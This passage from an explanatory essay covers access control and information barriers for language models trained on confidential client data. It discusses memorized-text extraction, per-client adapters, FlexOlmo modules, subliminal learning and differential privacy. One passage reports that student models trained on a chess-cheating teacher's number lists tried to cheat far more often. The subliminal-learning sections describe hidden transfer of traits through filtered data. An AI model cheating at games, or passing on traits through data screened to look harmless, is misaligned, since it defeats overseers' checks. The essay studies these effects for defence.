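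|---|---|---|
| public text | { } | all |
| public text and Oil-A's files | {A} | Oil-A's sessions and the auditor |
| public text and both clients' files | {A, B} | the auditor only |

With military labels, a model trained on one Secret document and a trillion public ones is itself Secret, and no role with a lower clearance may use it. This is an extreme case of label creep, because no rule lowers the label afterwards.

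Denning's rule takes no account of quantity. A developer might object that this makes it too pessimistic for trained models, since one document can hardly matter among so many. One can test this objection by trying to extract training documents from the weights.

### How much text comes back out

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

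Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. The rate varied enormously between books. The table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
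| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* when given only the first few words of the first chapter. Chance can't explain such results, because Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training and recovered only copyright notices and popular quotations.

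A security officer has to answer for particular documents, so the differences between books matter more than the average. An oil company's plan probably resembles *Sandman Slim* more than *Harry Potter*, since the internet isn't full of quotations from it. But a firm that trains a model on a small set of files may repeat them many times, which increases the risk. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried to recover 10,000 mathematical documents from several models. They recovered 0.1 percent from a model that hadn't been trained on the documents and 1.6 percent from one that had been trained on them three times. To check their method, they also trained a model on a small dataset 100 times and recovered 60 percent of it.

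A failed attempt to extract a document's text from a model doesn't prove that the document is safe. Cooper and colleagues recovered more text when they gave the models longer openings, and they describe their figures as a lower bound. A test for exact wording also misses cases where a model reveals a plan in paraphrase. A firm can therefore use such tests to show that the weights need a label, but not to justify removing it.

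The firm also cannot rely on telling the model who may know what. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that controlling access through the prompt was ineffective.

### A separate adapter for each client

To stop training from mixing its sources, the firm can keep them apart inside the model, most simply by training one model for each access level. *DOMBA* (2024) reports that this can make the models much less useful, because each level has too little data. For instance, one department's emails may not be enough to teach a model to write for the whole organisation.

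Jayaraman and colleagues instead start from an existing model that all users share, and train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each group of restricted files. They use a common method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. If W₀ is a table of weights in the shared model, training leaves W₀ alone and produces two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

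W = W₀ + BA (apart from a scaling factor).

Separate adapters give the firm separate containers again. The shared weights keep the label { }, Oil-A's adapter gets {A} and Oil-B's gets {B}. When a planner for Oil-B runs, ordinary software loads only Oil-B's adapter. The output then depends on the shared weights, that adapter and the context, none of which depends on Oil-A's files. So the reference monitor assumption holds for the weights, as long as the software always loads the right adapter.

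The difficulty comes when someone is allowed to read several groups of files, like an analyst who advises both an oil company and a bank. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three solutions. The software can run both adapters and average their effects, merge them into one adapter beforehand, or use a new adapter trained on both sets of files. In one test, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions divided into ten topics, to measure how much more accurately Llama 3.1 8B answered with the right adapters than with the wrong ones.

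| How the model combines two topics | Extra training | Gain in accuracy from the right adapters |
|---|---|---|
| runs both adapters | none | 20 percentage points |
| merges the adapters | none | 18 percentage points |
| uses an adapter trained on both topics | one adapter per combination | 59 percentage points |

Training on each combination works best, but the number of combinations can double with each new group. A Chinese Wall reduces that number. In Brewer and Nash's example of nine companies in three conflict-of-interest classes, an analyst may read about at most one company in each class, so only 4³ − 1 = 63 combinations need an adapter, compared with 2⁹ − 1 = 511 without the wall.

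*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters interfere because they push the weights in overlapping directions. A merging method designed to account for those directions did no better than plain averaging. But the models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly with either method, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

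The two teams also interpret the same audit in opposite ways. The auditor loads one group's adapter and checks how well the model's confidence separates that group's training records from another group's. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Jayaraman and colleagues mostly got scores near 1 and took them as evidence that the barrier works. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues got about 0.6 and concluded that adapters give no strong privacy guarantee, because 0.6 is still above chance.

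Both are partly right, because the score measures two things. A high score suggests that the other group's records did not get into the adapter, which is what the wall requires. It also means that anyone who can use the adapter can tell which records went into it. This is harmful only if the firm lets them use the adapter but not read those records. The score could stay high even if one sensitive record had got into the wrong adapter, so the firm still needs to check how it sorted the training data.

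*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability in a model's weights. This is a good argument against dividing up a model after training, but a weaker one against adapters, which keep the restricted files away from the shared weights from the start. The paper proposes steering the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions, but this leaves the secrets in the shared weights, so the label problem remains.

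### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Adapters are small, but some owners want to contribute enough data to extend what a model can do. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for owners who will not hand over their data. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several modules and a router that selects which modules process each token.

1. The developers train a model on public text and give each owner a copy.
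2. Each owner trains a new module on its own data, next to the public one, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It also trains the numbers that tell the router when to use the module.
3. The developers put all the modules and their router numbers into one model, without seeing the data.
4. To withdraw an owner's data, the software removes that owner's module and its router numbers.

The full version combined public text with seven collections treated as restricted, including news, code and academic papers, though some were public data standing in for private data. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method for combining separately trained models. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

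The FlexOlmo paper measured how much separation reduces performance, using a smaller version with three restricted collections. This version scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data without separation scored 51.5. Training without separation used about twice as much computing power, and with equal computing power it scored 46.3. But FlexOlmo takes more computation to run, because the full version uses 20 billion weights for each token, while the public model has 7 billion in total.

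Shi and colleagues state that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. This seems right for the basic design, but an optional last step weakens the guarantee. In that step, each owner trains a classifier on its private data to find similar public documents, which the developers use to adjust the router numbers for all the modules. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining numbers still reflect the documents its classifier selected. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, since the private data affects the result without anyone copying it. The effect is probably tiny, and the developers can avoid it by skipping the step, though this lowers the full version's score from 52.4 to 51.3.

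Withdrawing a module protects its owner's data only in sessions that run without it. With the mathematics module loaded, Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7 percent of the documents they tried to recover. The module therefore needs the same label as its training data, and the software has to decide for each session whether to load it.

### Secrets only in the context

The firm can avoid these problems by training on public text and giving the model confidential files only in its context. The weights then keep the label { }, and the system needs to track only the join of the labels in each context.

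This lowers performance somewhat, because the model never learns from the client's files and has to read the relevant ones again in each session. *DOMBA* argues that models must be trained on restricted data to be useful to organisations. That may be true of a model that has to write in a house style, but the advisory firm mainly needs its planner to have particular facts, which the firm can put in the context.

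The information barrier must also cover the software that chooses the files. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and puts the best matches into the context. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that this adds to the risk of leaks that training on internal data already creates. The program should therefore compare labels before it searches, so that Oil-B's planner never gets a passage from Oil-A's files.

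The firm must also take the label { } on trust, because a buyer can't inspect the training data of most models. The novelists whose books were in Books3 had not agreed to let a model reproduce them. If one of Oil-A's plans had leaked onto the internet before training, the weights might contain it.

This is still the best default for keeping one client's secrets from another. The barrier is as strict as with separate adapters, and the firm can change a file's label without retraining.

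### Numbers that carry a preference

The access rules also assume that information stays in containers with the right labels. People usually decide whether a file is secret by looking at what it contains, and in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed how badly this can fail when one model trains on another's output. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

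1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except such numbers and the marks between them, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on these examples, without telling it about the animal.
5. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

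In one series of experiments with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. The best-performing student model did so in 50.4 percent, although it was trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more complicated things than a preference for wolves can pass in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model on an arbitrary mathematical function that turned four numbers into four others and that no student could have known. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general questions, and the researchers removed everything with digits or words related to the task. The predictions of a student trained on the rest explained 38 percent of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and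 27 percent for the best simple linear formula.

Besides the text, that student received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point. A student trained on the text alone learned only the format of the answers. Text alone was enough in another experiment, in which a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters. In a third experiment, training on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9 to 58.3 percent.

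These experiments passed on tendencies and skills, but not the text of any document. Even so, they undermine the idea that removing every mention of the secret makes a model's output safe. Brewer and Nash's sanitized dataset depends on this kind of removal.

Denning's rule handles the case correctly if the firm follows it exactly. The numbers are the output of a model that had read something at {A}, so they get the label {A}, and so do the weights of any student trained on them. The leak happens when somebody looks at the file, sees only numbers and relabels it as public.

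### Whether the models must be related

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction. In a copy of the same model, that direction also represents loving cats. Other models represent concepts differently, so training on the numbers doesn't give them the preference.

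Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the firm can reduce the leak, but not stop it, by using unrelated models on the two sides of a barrier. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
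|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| different architecture | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

A few unrelated pairs did much better than the median, and one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61 percentage points. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with very small models, and their strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, related models had no consistent advantage.

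Shuffling the data may not help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In the small Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained. Cloud's team had found that shuffling removed most of the effect in a larger model, so a firm can't assume a filter tested on one model will work on another.

The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a clear effect with the original method in only one of four models, and no clear effect for a more complicated belief, that AI is superior to humans. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

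Tang and colleagues got the effect in a small model while training all its weights. Nief and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it a fragile artifact of LoRA, which they did because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found that the effect depends on the prompt. Their student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the standard opening prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9 percent without that prompt. This makes the channel hard to exploit, but an inspector who tests the student with a different prompt may find nothing.

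The effect is strongest when the roles run on the same model, as they often do in a pipeline. But the experiments all involved training, so they don't cover a planner that only reads another role's numbers in its context. The firm should be careful about training its next model on outputs from Oil-A's sessions, even if someone has removed everything about Oil-A from them.

A reader can also work out a secret from facts everyone is allowed to know. Oil-B's planner might infer where Oil-A intends to drill from public records of leases, ship movements and job advertisements. No access rule prevents this, and it doesn't violate noninterference if the policy allows Oil-A's public actions to affect everyone. For sanitized information, Brewer and Nash assumed there was enough data to hide each company. They were writing about human analysts with limited time. A model that can compare thousands of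 records in one session probably needs far fewer clues, so an average that safely hid a company's data in 1989 may no longer do so.

### Leaks by degrees

Bell and LaPadula's rules and the original definition of noninterference treat a leak as a yes-or-no matter. Differential privacy instead limits how much difference a piece of training data can make. Like noninterference, it compares two runs, here one training run with the piece of data and one without it. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one unit, such as one person's record. A training method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

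P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the unit has no effect on the probability of any model. This is a probabilistic form of noninterference.

A training method can learn from its data only if ε is above zero. At ε = 0, changing one unit of the data has no effect on the distribution of models the method produces. Since one can turn any dataset into any other by changing one unit at a time, the method would produce the same distribution whatever the data was.

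*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The training method limits how much each sequence of text can affect an update, then adds random noise. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Since e² is about 7.4, adding a sequence to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without the sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a password, training on the sequence could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. An attacker's chance of guessing the secret can grow by at most the same factor, so the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ 7.4, or about 2.9 bits.

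This guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in several sequences, because the factors multiply. A plan of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, which raises the factor to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million chance could become 2 percent. VaultGemma's developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. Seven copies of one sequence raise the factor to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the guarantee then puts no limit on the chance in this example.

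In practice the protection may be much stronger than the guarantee. The developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no memorization, even counting near matches, while every earlier Gemma model without this protection had a detectable amount.

But the noise makes the model less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, neither of which has the protection.

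| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss of factual accuracy. VaultGemma's average score on AI topics was 43.2 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for Gemma 3.

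Noise can also reduce accuracy when it is added outside training. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds it to the similarity scores that a program uses to choose documents for a model's context. In one test with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy with retrieval fell from 55 to 39 percent at ε = 1. It recovered to between 52 and 55 percent at ε = 100, but a limit of e¹⁰⁰ is too loose to guarantee much.

Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because they hold that a system either achieves access control or doesn't. They are right about the wall between two oil companies. Differential privacy would have to protect everything the firm holds about Oil-A as a single unit, and a guarantee strong enough to hide all of it would stop the model from learning anything useful from it. Differential privacy suits cases where a model should learn from many people's records without revealing any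 one of them.

The two protections can be combined. Shi and colleagues advise owners of private or sensitive data to train their FlexOlmo modules with differential privacy before contributing them. If Oil-A trained its module this way on employee records, the software would keep the module out of Oil-B's sessions, and the noise added in training would limit what Oil-A's own planner could reveal about any one employee.
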